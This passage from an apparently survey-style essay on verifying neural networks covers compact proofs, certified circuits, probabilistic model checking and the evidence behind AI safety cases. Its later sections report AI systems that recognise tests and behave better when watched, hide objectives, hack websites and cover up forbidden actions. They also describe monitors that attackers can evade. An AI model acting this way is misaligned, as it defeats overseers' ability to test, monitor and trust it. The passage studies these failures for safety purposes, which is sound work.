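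If each case is a claim, a sound verifier has 100% exclusion because it certifies no false claims, and a complete verifier has 100% coverage because it certifies every true one. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier could be complete by certifying everything or sound by certifying nothing. Researchers usually insist on soundness and accept that some true claims will go unproved.

### Compact proofs

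Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of networks into proofs about their accuracy. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the claim, such as "the network is right on at least a share b of all inputs".
2. Use the explanation to sort the inputs into groups that the network should treat alike.
3. Write a program that computes b from the network's weights, one group at a time. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst value it could take.
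4. Prove, once and for any weights, that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. This argument and the record of running the program together form the proof.

A false explanation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee but not to a false one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two extreme programs that need no explanation. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it leads to a program that is much faster than the second and gives a much better bound than the first.

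Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The explanation is that a single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The researchers proved that a network of this type is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. These contain at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases to check is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time, or replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. The researchers wrote 102 such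 programs. The table shows some of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, worst cases added separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Direct path simplified, better error bound | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Direct path simplified, crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

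(The direct path carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head.)

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The figures further down are lower because the program assumes the worst, not because the networks make more mistakes. For example, one part of the network might lower the right answer's score by 5 only if the largest number is 10, and another might do so only if it is 60. Adding the two worst cases gives a loss of 10, although no sequence can cause both. Gross and colleagues reduced this overestimate by moving whatever depends on the shared number into one term, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

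The bound also tended to be tighter in networks that fit the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same kind. The method therefore tests both whether an explanation is specific enough and whether it is correct. If the explanation is too vague, the program has to check almost every case or produce a poor bound. If it is specific but wrong, the worst-case assumptions lower the bound.

### Errors that add up

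Every approximation in such a proof leaves a small unexplained error, and the program has to compute the bound as if these errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel in practice.

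The problem grows with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features describe several layers at once. The error follows a simple rule:

error after layer l ≤ K × error after layer l − 1 + new error at layer l

K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two activations. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after 12 layers is about 41. These bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for a full model, even one with only 33 million parameters.

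Later work has extended compact proofs to harder tasks, but not to large networks. Wu and colleagues trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful bound. A new explanation combined elements of both. Using it, a program three times as fast as trying every input guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The other 55% might be just as accurate, since a low bound can result from a flaw in either the network or the explanation.

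In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier explanations of such networks described the inputs and outputs of the MLP layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so together the neurons approximate an integral. The widths of the rectangles limit how far the sum of their areas can be from the true area. The researchers could therefore bound the error of this step from the weights, without running the network on all 3,481 inputs.

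In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. One difficulty he described is showing that many directions in a network are nearly at right angles. If training placed them more or less at random, the proof has to compare every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million features. A systematic arrangement would take much less computation to check. He suggested that researchers may have to rearrange networks so that what happens to work on average works systematically.

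*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries something similar with the dictionary. A penalty during training doubled the share of each neuron's input that comes from its strongest feature, from 30% to 60%, and the dictionary still reconstructed the activations almost as well. This reduces the error from interactions between features, but not enough for a proof about the full model.

### Certified circuits

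Sampled tests of circuits depend on the chosen prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used a verifier to search for circuits in image classifiers and in one network that steers aircraft on the ground. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network and had the verifier prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The resulting circuits can have three kinds of guarantee:

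- **Inputs.** The circuit stays close to the network for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most 0.01 in each pixel.
- **Replaced activations.** The circuit stays close to the network whichever values the components outside it take, as long as some input in the region could produce those values.
- **Minimality.** Nobody can remove parts of the circuit without losing the other guarantees.

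In the tiny network where either of two paths is enough, the second guarantee would have rejected the circuit with only path A. This is because that circuit gives the wrong output when the input is 0 and path B is fixed at 1 instead of 0.

Hadad and colleagues also ran ordinary searches, which checked each candidate circuit on only a few images, and tested the resulting circuits with the same verifier. The table shows the number of components in each network and the percentage of ordinary circuits that passed.

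| Task | Components | Input guarantee | Replacement guarantee (found with zeros) | Replacement guarantee (found with averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

All circuits from the verified search passed, which was guaranteed because that search removed a component only if the verifier approved. It is more informative that many ordinary circuits failed on inputs close to the images on which their search had tested them.

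A guarantee can also be easier to get for a circuit that excludes fewer components. For the photographs, circuits with a guarantee about replaced activations kept 66 of the 72 components on average. For the digits, circuits with a guarantee about inputs kept 16 of 31 components when each pixel could change by 0.01, and 29 of 31 when it could change by 0.05.

Minimality is hard to establish by removing one component at a time, because some components can only be removed together. Suppose a network receives x between 0 and 1 and adds up three components with the values x, −x and x, so its output is x. Removing any one component changes the output to 0 or 2x, so a one-by-one search will keep all three. But removing the first two together leaves the output at x. Hadad and colleagues proved that a one-by-one search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit always keeps it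 faithful. Their first two guarantees together ensure this under certain conditions on the regions.

Even then, a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the network. To find out, they looked for small groups of components whose removal makes the full network fail the check. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a minimum size. In tests on 50 images of digits, some circuits were exactly this size, so no smaller faithful circuit could exist.

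Each certified circuit covers only the regions around three images of the same kind. For the photographs, finding a circuit with guaranteed replacement values took about 90 minutes, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

### Very small regions in language models

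In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-2 small. For two attention heads from the name-completion circuit that supposedly detect repeated names, they asked whether the token that gets the most attention stays the same when all the inputs change slightly. They could certify this for one head on all 60 prompts at a perturbation of 0.0005 and on 95% of them at 0.001. For the other head, they could certify it on only one prompt, even at 0.0005.

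This seems to separate two heads that researchers had given the same label, but the method is incomplete, so the missing certificates don't prove that the second head's attention shifts. The second head also attended most to the expected token on only 36 of the original 60 prompts. For deeper layers, the bounds rely on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and enlarged by a safety factor, so these certificates depend on that factor being large enough.

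The regions are also tiny. The researchers estimate that perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A certificate for a region this small therefore covers many numerical inputs the model could process, but no other sentence a user could type.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) chose regions closer to real text by replacing words with synonyms, and tried to bound how far a dictionary's reconstruction could depart from the model. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to make verification easier reduced the proven bound on the reconstruction error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that a feature would remain among the strongest when the words changed for only two or three of the top 20.

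Part of the instability may come from the model, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The proof also covers one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet track the whole set of reworded sentences through the model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from the activations of particular sentences. The proof doesn't cover rewordings whose activations fall outside that region.

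### Bounding the probability of an event

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an event is across all of them. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, do this by building a tree of possible continuations for each prompt. They follow every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, stop when a path becomes too unlikely or too long, and keep track of the probability they have dropped. For an event that depends on the finished answer,

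probability found ≤ true probability ≤ probability found + probability dropped

Suppose the finished answers in the tree that break a rule have a total probability of 2%, and the dropped branches have a total probability of 5%. The model then breaks the rule between 2% and 7% of the time. If no finished answer in the tree breaks the rule, the model could still break it up to 5% of the time.

The tree is an under-approximation, so it can prove that a violation is possible but not that one is impossible, which would require an over-approximation. Spieker and colleagues state this limit and tighten the range by expanding the most probable of the dropped branches.

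The main example was a four-layer model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that lists the steps for manufacturing a part. A version trained on 15% of the data got every test sequence right when it always chose the most likely token. But it gave more than 9% of its probability to other sequences, which could appear if its answers were sampled. In versions trained on very little data, the most likely of these other sequences put the steps in the wrong order. The accuracy score would not have shown either problem.

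A weighted automaton has a number on each transition and can give every string a probability. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* includes a test that draws samples from a model and checks whether its distribution is close to that of some such automaton. The distance between two distributions P and Q is

distance = sum over all strings s of |P(s) − Q(s)|

The test has a tolerance ε for this distance and a confidence level, so it provides statistical evidence, not certainty. If the model passes, researchers can cautiously study the automaton in its place. At a distance of 0.02, the probability of any event can differ by up to 0.01, so an output the model produces once in 10,000 answers could be absent from the automaton. Closeness therefore supports claims about common behaviour much better than claims that something never happens.

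### Proofs by induction

These methods can cover inputs of unlimited length only if the network has a repeating structure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic step by step on a grid that can grow as needed. At each step, a network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. Networks trained on 25 worked examples of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, passed tests with 5,000-digit numbers.

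Those tests don't show what happens at 5,001 digits, or on unusual sums of any length. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, added random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training, but it failed in later tests when a carry had to pass through many digits. Random sums rarely contain such long carries, because each further digit halves the chance that the carry continues.

Induction can prove that a machine is correct for inputs of every length. Suppose an extracted machine adds two binary numbers from right to left and stores the carry. The claim is that, after any number of steps, the digits written so far and the stored carry are correct. This is true at the start, when the machine has written nothing and the carry is 0. Each step has eight possible cases, since there are two possible carries and four possible pairs of digits. If the machine writes the correct digit and stores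 the correct carry in all eight, the claim remains true after every step, so the machine is correct for numbers of any length.

Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state machines from their trained networks and proved that these machines follow the intended procedures for addition, multiplication and the simulation of arbitrary programs. The networks store their state as lists of numbers, and the same conclusion holds for them only if those states remain stable. The researchers supported that assumption with tests but did not prove it.

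### Choosing the property

A proof is only as informative as the property it establishes. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on the largest-number task allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers. By itself, it would allow a network to fail on every sequence containing only numbers below 29. It also weights all sequences equally, so it guarantees little about the network's accuracy for a user who mostly enters small numbers.

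Some properties are easy to prove even for an uninformative explanation. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a dictionary in which the same safe-looking features are active for every input. A verifier could prove that these features never change when someone rewords a sentence, but the features would reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require a bound on the reconstruction error.

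The property also has to be precise enough for a program to check. Spieker and colleagues could define the correct order of manufacturing steps by dividing 20 operations into three phases, and they used a separate chemistry program to judge molecules. Such definitions can still be incomplete. For example, the specification for ranking numbers by frequency left out the rule for ties.

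## Which safety claims each kind of validation supports

Suppose a company wants to let an AI coding agent work on its servers and needs to know whether the agent will delete files outside the project folder. A single log file could show that the agent can do this, but no current method can show that a large model never will.

### From approximations to safety claims

As before, B is the set of cases that really occur, which here means everything the agent would do on any task in some domain. P is the set of cases that an explanation of the agent permits. "The agent never does X" follows from two conditions:

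1. Every case in B is also in P, so the explanation permits everything the agent does.
2. No case of X is in P, so the explanation forbids X.

If both hold, B can't contain a case of X. The explanation must be an over-approximation with 100% coverage of the whole domain.

The claim "the agent can do X" is true if B contains at least one case of X. A single observed case, such as one confirmed deletion, proves it without any explanation. An explanation can also prove it before X is observed, if the explanation is an under-approximation (it permits only things the agent does) and at least one of those things is X.

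Researchers usually measure coverage on a sample. If the explanation forbids X, every real case of X is one that the explanation misses, so

share of real cases that are X ≤ 1 − coverage

Suppose the explanation is "the agent changes files only in the project folder", and it held in all 3,000 sessions of a random sample. Coverage is then probably above 99.9%, so the agent probably changes files outside the folder in fewer than one session in 1,000. For a company that runs 50,000 sessions a day, that could mean up to 50 such sessions a day. A larger sample would lower this limit, but not to zero.

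Exclusion matters for a claim that X is absent because an explanation that is too vague won't rule out X. If X is deleting files, "the agent runs commands" covers everything the agent does but still permits X, since deleting files is also a command. Overall exclusion can be very low, though, because the only wrongly permitted cases that matter for this claim are cases of X. "The agent only reads files" permits the agent to read millions of files it will never open, but if it covers everything the agent does, it rules out X.

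A vague explanation can still serve as an alarm. If the agent deletes outside files only on tasks that mention cleaning up, an alarm on all such tasks will catch every deletion. It will also raise false alarms on the many clean-up tasks where the agent behaves well, because the explanation doesn't rule those tasks out.

Some safety claims are about what is inside a model, such as "this model has no hidden objective". Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same test results as a model that has none. Testing every possible input would reveal anything the objective could make the model do, but this is impossible for a language model, and the untested inputs may be the ones on which the model would act on its objective.

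### Five claims and their evidence

The table lists the evidence that five common kinds of claim need, and the methods that can supply it now.

| Claim | Coverage | Exclusion | Causal evidence | Domain | Methods available now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One confirmed case | Not needed | Not needed | Any setting that matters | Ordinary testing |
| X has this cause | Changing other factors has no effect on X | Removing the named cause makes X rarer | An intervention that beats a matched null | The kinds of prompts tested | Repeated prompt edits, patching and steering with controls |
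| A monitor catches X at a stated error rate | Share of real cases it flags | Share of its flags that are right, at a realistic base rate | Not needed | New cases of every kind expected in use | Probes, for known kinds of X |
| An intervention changes only X | X is gone even after rewording or retraining | Everything else stays the same | Comparison with random edits of equal size | All uses of the model | Editing and steering, with incomplete tests for side effects |
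| X is absent | 100% | The explanation forbids X | Proof that any simplified model matches the original | Every input | Exhaustive tests and proofs, for small networks or narrow domains |

Claims about causes are among the easiest to support. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The researchers traced the drop to attention heads in which harm-detecting features interact with a refusal feature, making the heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. They also tested rival explanations, such as that the model believes the wrong answer in a harmful context.

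This is good evidence that the feature is a cause of the wrong answers on these questions. About nine of the 129 remain wrong, so it may not be the only cause. The result also doesn't rule out other effects of suppressing the feature. A refusal feature presumably contributes to other refusals too, including ones the developer wants to keep.

A claim about a monitor's error rate needs no causal evidence, but the measured rate can go out of date. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, interpretability tools can fail silently. A monitor raises no error when its features stop tracking the concept on new kinds of input, and attackers who know which features it uses can write prompts that don't activate them. The survey therefore recommends measuring performance continuously on live data and testing monitors against people trying to defeat them.

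Errors in a rate can also spread into policy arguments. Seth and Sankarapu argue that suitable methods exist, citing deception probes that detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the threshold for these 2025 probes was wrong, so at least one of those detection rates was much too high.

"The intervention changes only X" is partly a claim of absence, because it implies that nothing else changes. Early methods for editing facts in a model's weights damaged its general abilities. Newer methods do less damage, but tests for side effects can only sample what a model is used for. The intervention also has to remove X completely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods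 they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. A low score on questions about the topic is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

### "No deception circuit was found"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a hypothetical example of a claim that goes beyond its evidence. A team reports that it found no deception circuit, but its analysis covered only 30% of the model's computations, so there could be one in the other 70%.

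How much the result should reassure anyone depends on how the search works. Suppose the team had put the chance of such a circuit at 20%, that the circuit would be equally likely to sit anywhere, and that the search never misses one in the part it covers. After a clean result, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

A search of 30% of the model has lowered the chance by only five percentage points, even with a perfect detector.

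Circuits also consist of several parts, which may be far apart. If a circuit has five parts at random places, there is about a 0.2% chance that all five lie in the examined 30%, and an 83% chance that at least one does. The search is therefore nearly worthless if the team must see the whole circuit to recognise it, and fairly good if one part is enough. The team can't tell from a coverage figure which case applies, but could find out by running the same search on models with planted deception circuits and counting how many of them it finds.

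Two other examples in the survey involve a biased choice of where to look. A safety team examines the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless labels can also contribute to deception, and the team didn't examine them. Labels that are too broad or incomplete make this more likely.

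The other example concerns simplified models. Researchers often trace circuits through a replacement model that rebuilds the network's activations from dictionary features, because the original is too hard to interpret directly. Two networks can produce the same output by different computations, so a circuit missing from the replacement may still exist in the original. The analysis also omits whatever the replacement fails to reconstruct, and the loss that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-4 is large enough that such an analysis could easily miss a mechanism.

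Finding and removing a deception circuit doesn't justify claiming that deception is absent either. The survey describes a report that such a circuit was completely removed, even though a backup pathway took over afterward, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

The survey's remedy is to state what the team examined. Instead of "no deception circuit exists", the team could write "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". Even this leaves out something important. Attribution scores measure how much each part contributed to particular outputs, so if the model was honest on all the prompts used, a deception circuit might have had no influence and a low score. A fuller statement might read:

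> We searched the 10% of connections with the highest attribution scores on 2,000 prompts, half of which gave the model a reason to deceive. We found no deception circuit. The same search found 14 of 20 circuits planted in similar models.

The numbers here are invented, but each sentence in this statement is a claim another team could check. The last one also shows that the search misses a substantial share of circuits. It may miss a larger share of naturally arising circuits, since planted ones could be easier to find.

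### DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

Developers increasingly write down why they consider a model safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument for this, with evidence for each step. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

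- To cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- Evaluations on proxy tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

This argument has the same form as the derivation above. Let P be everything that a model without one of these abilities could do. The premise about evaluations implies that the model's behaviour is inside P, and the premise about harm implies that severe harm is outside P. If either premise is false, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

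Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months on this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples of severe harm that needed no stealth, both caused by a single change that ordinary controls let through. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

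Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. They contradict DeepMind's assumption that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short analogy supporting that assumption, and better evidence from inside the model wouldn't have helped, because the assumption is about companies and their controls. Both incidents were accidents, though, so they don't show that a model with hidden goals would get a harmful change approved.

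The reviewers also had trouble establishing the case's domain. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not state how long the conclusion would remain valid. This matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They still praised it as unusually explicit for a public justification.

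### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes weaker claims about a harder subject, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the report's definition of misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model that "need not be observable". A computation qualifies only if it can influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it, perhaps with interpretability tools that don't exist yet, would find it unethical or otherwise unacceptable.

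"Pervasive" misalignment would occur on a broad range of inputs, so it would probably show up in training or evaluation. The report is less confident about misalignment limited to particular contexts, and claims only that the expected harm from it is low. This fits what samples can establish, because a sample may not include a rare context. Mowshowitz objects that the narrow context could be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, which would make such misalignment at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

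Anthropic supports its claim that misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. The report describes misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone. Combining them is reasonable if they can fail independently. If each made misalignment three times less likely, four independent lines would make it 81 times less likely. But if a model's ability to recognise tests undermined all four, together they would provide little more evidence than one.

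Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three of those occasions. Anthropic noticed only during a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. Someone who read 3,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 6% chance of finding one of the three attacks. Any one of the transcripts could have revealed the unintended access, but only to a reader who checked for it. Reading more transcripts would therefore help to find rare events like the attacks, but it wouldn't help to find a problem that nobody thought to look for.

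METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they thought it was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

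The METR review therefore relies on what the models can't do, much like DeepMind's safety case, and its conclusion will weaken as models improve. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public report can't fully check this judgement.

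### Should safety claims require evidence from inside the model?

Seth and Sankarapu count 17 laws, guidelines and other instruments that at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026. They argue that these increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but think that claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive require evidence from inside the model. They propose that developers let outside evaluators use probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training, and that legal texts limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry.

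In one blind test, several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than one that had no access to the training data. This doesn't show that the tools helped, because access to the data could explain the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a clearer case, in which researchers used a model's activations to detect a backdoor that standard behavioural tests had missed. But other researchers had planted that backdoor, so it was already clear that there was something to find.

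Evidence from inside the model also has to meet the two conditions for a claim of absence. A probe that finds no deception on 3,000 prompts has sampled the activations, just as an ordinary test samples the outputs. The probe may do better than the ordinary test if a model conceals its goals in its outputs but not in its activations. The survey warns that capable models could learn to hide information in their activations too, such as by spreading a computation over many components. Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, so their argument shows that such evidence is needed, but not that it is sufficient.

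Some prominent interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for guarantees of this kind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. As quoted in the forum post *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". He added that the field had already achieved useful things. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on safety problems, and would measure its progress on concrete tasks.

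Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to explain the whole model to show that the 0% was misleading. However, interpreting the size of the increase does require a control, such as subtracting a random direction of the same size.

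A tool that misses many flaws can still help show that a model can do something, but it gives only weak evidence that the model never does. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and that a tool finds 40% of the flaws but also raises an alarm for 5% of sound models. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 47%, which could easily change a developer's decision about release. A clean result lowers the chance only to 6.6%, so it should reassure the developer very little.

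Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, but felt afterwards that they had learned little from these about whether the method was useful. They learned more from predictions that could fail. For example, they expected probes built on dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly false. They don't rule out that the more ambitious goals could be reached with more time.

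Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that only read text may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this. Monitoring models and finding the causes of particular incidents both need evidence that researchers can collect now, and neither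 requires proof that something is absent.

In an audit before a release, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) used such tools to describe Claude Opus 4.6's activations and find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They then checked the findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts. That check is essential because nothing in the tools' training directly rewards accurate descriptions, and similar tools did not help Karvonen and colleagues' agents predict the effects of prompt edits. Such tools can be useful as a source of leads for other tests even if many of their descriptions are wrong.

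Critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability research takes more resources than methods that only look at outputs, so judging both by the same scores favours whatever beats the simpler method over whatever improves understanding. The post criticises natural-language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. The DeepMind team's experience with reconstruction scores suggests that research without practical tests can also go on for a long time without producing understanding. But the critics' objection does apply to claims that X is absent, because a tool that improves decisions today need not bring anyone closer to explaining everything a large model does. Without such an explanation, a developer can only put an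 upper limit on how often X is likely to happen.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that developers should generally be free to deploy models that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, even without a complete understanding of how they work, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. For the coding agent, a limit of one bad session in 1,000 may be acceptable if the agent works on a copy of the project and the company keeps backups. If the agent has access to the only copy of a hospital's records, the same limit is far too high, and the company would do better to block the agent from deleting files than to rely on an explanation of why it won't.
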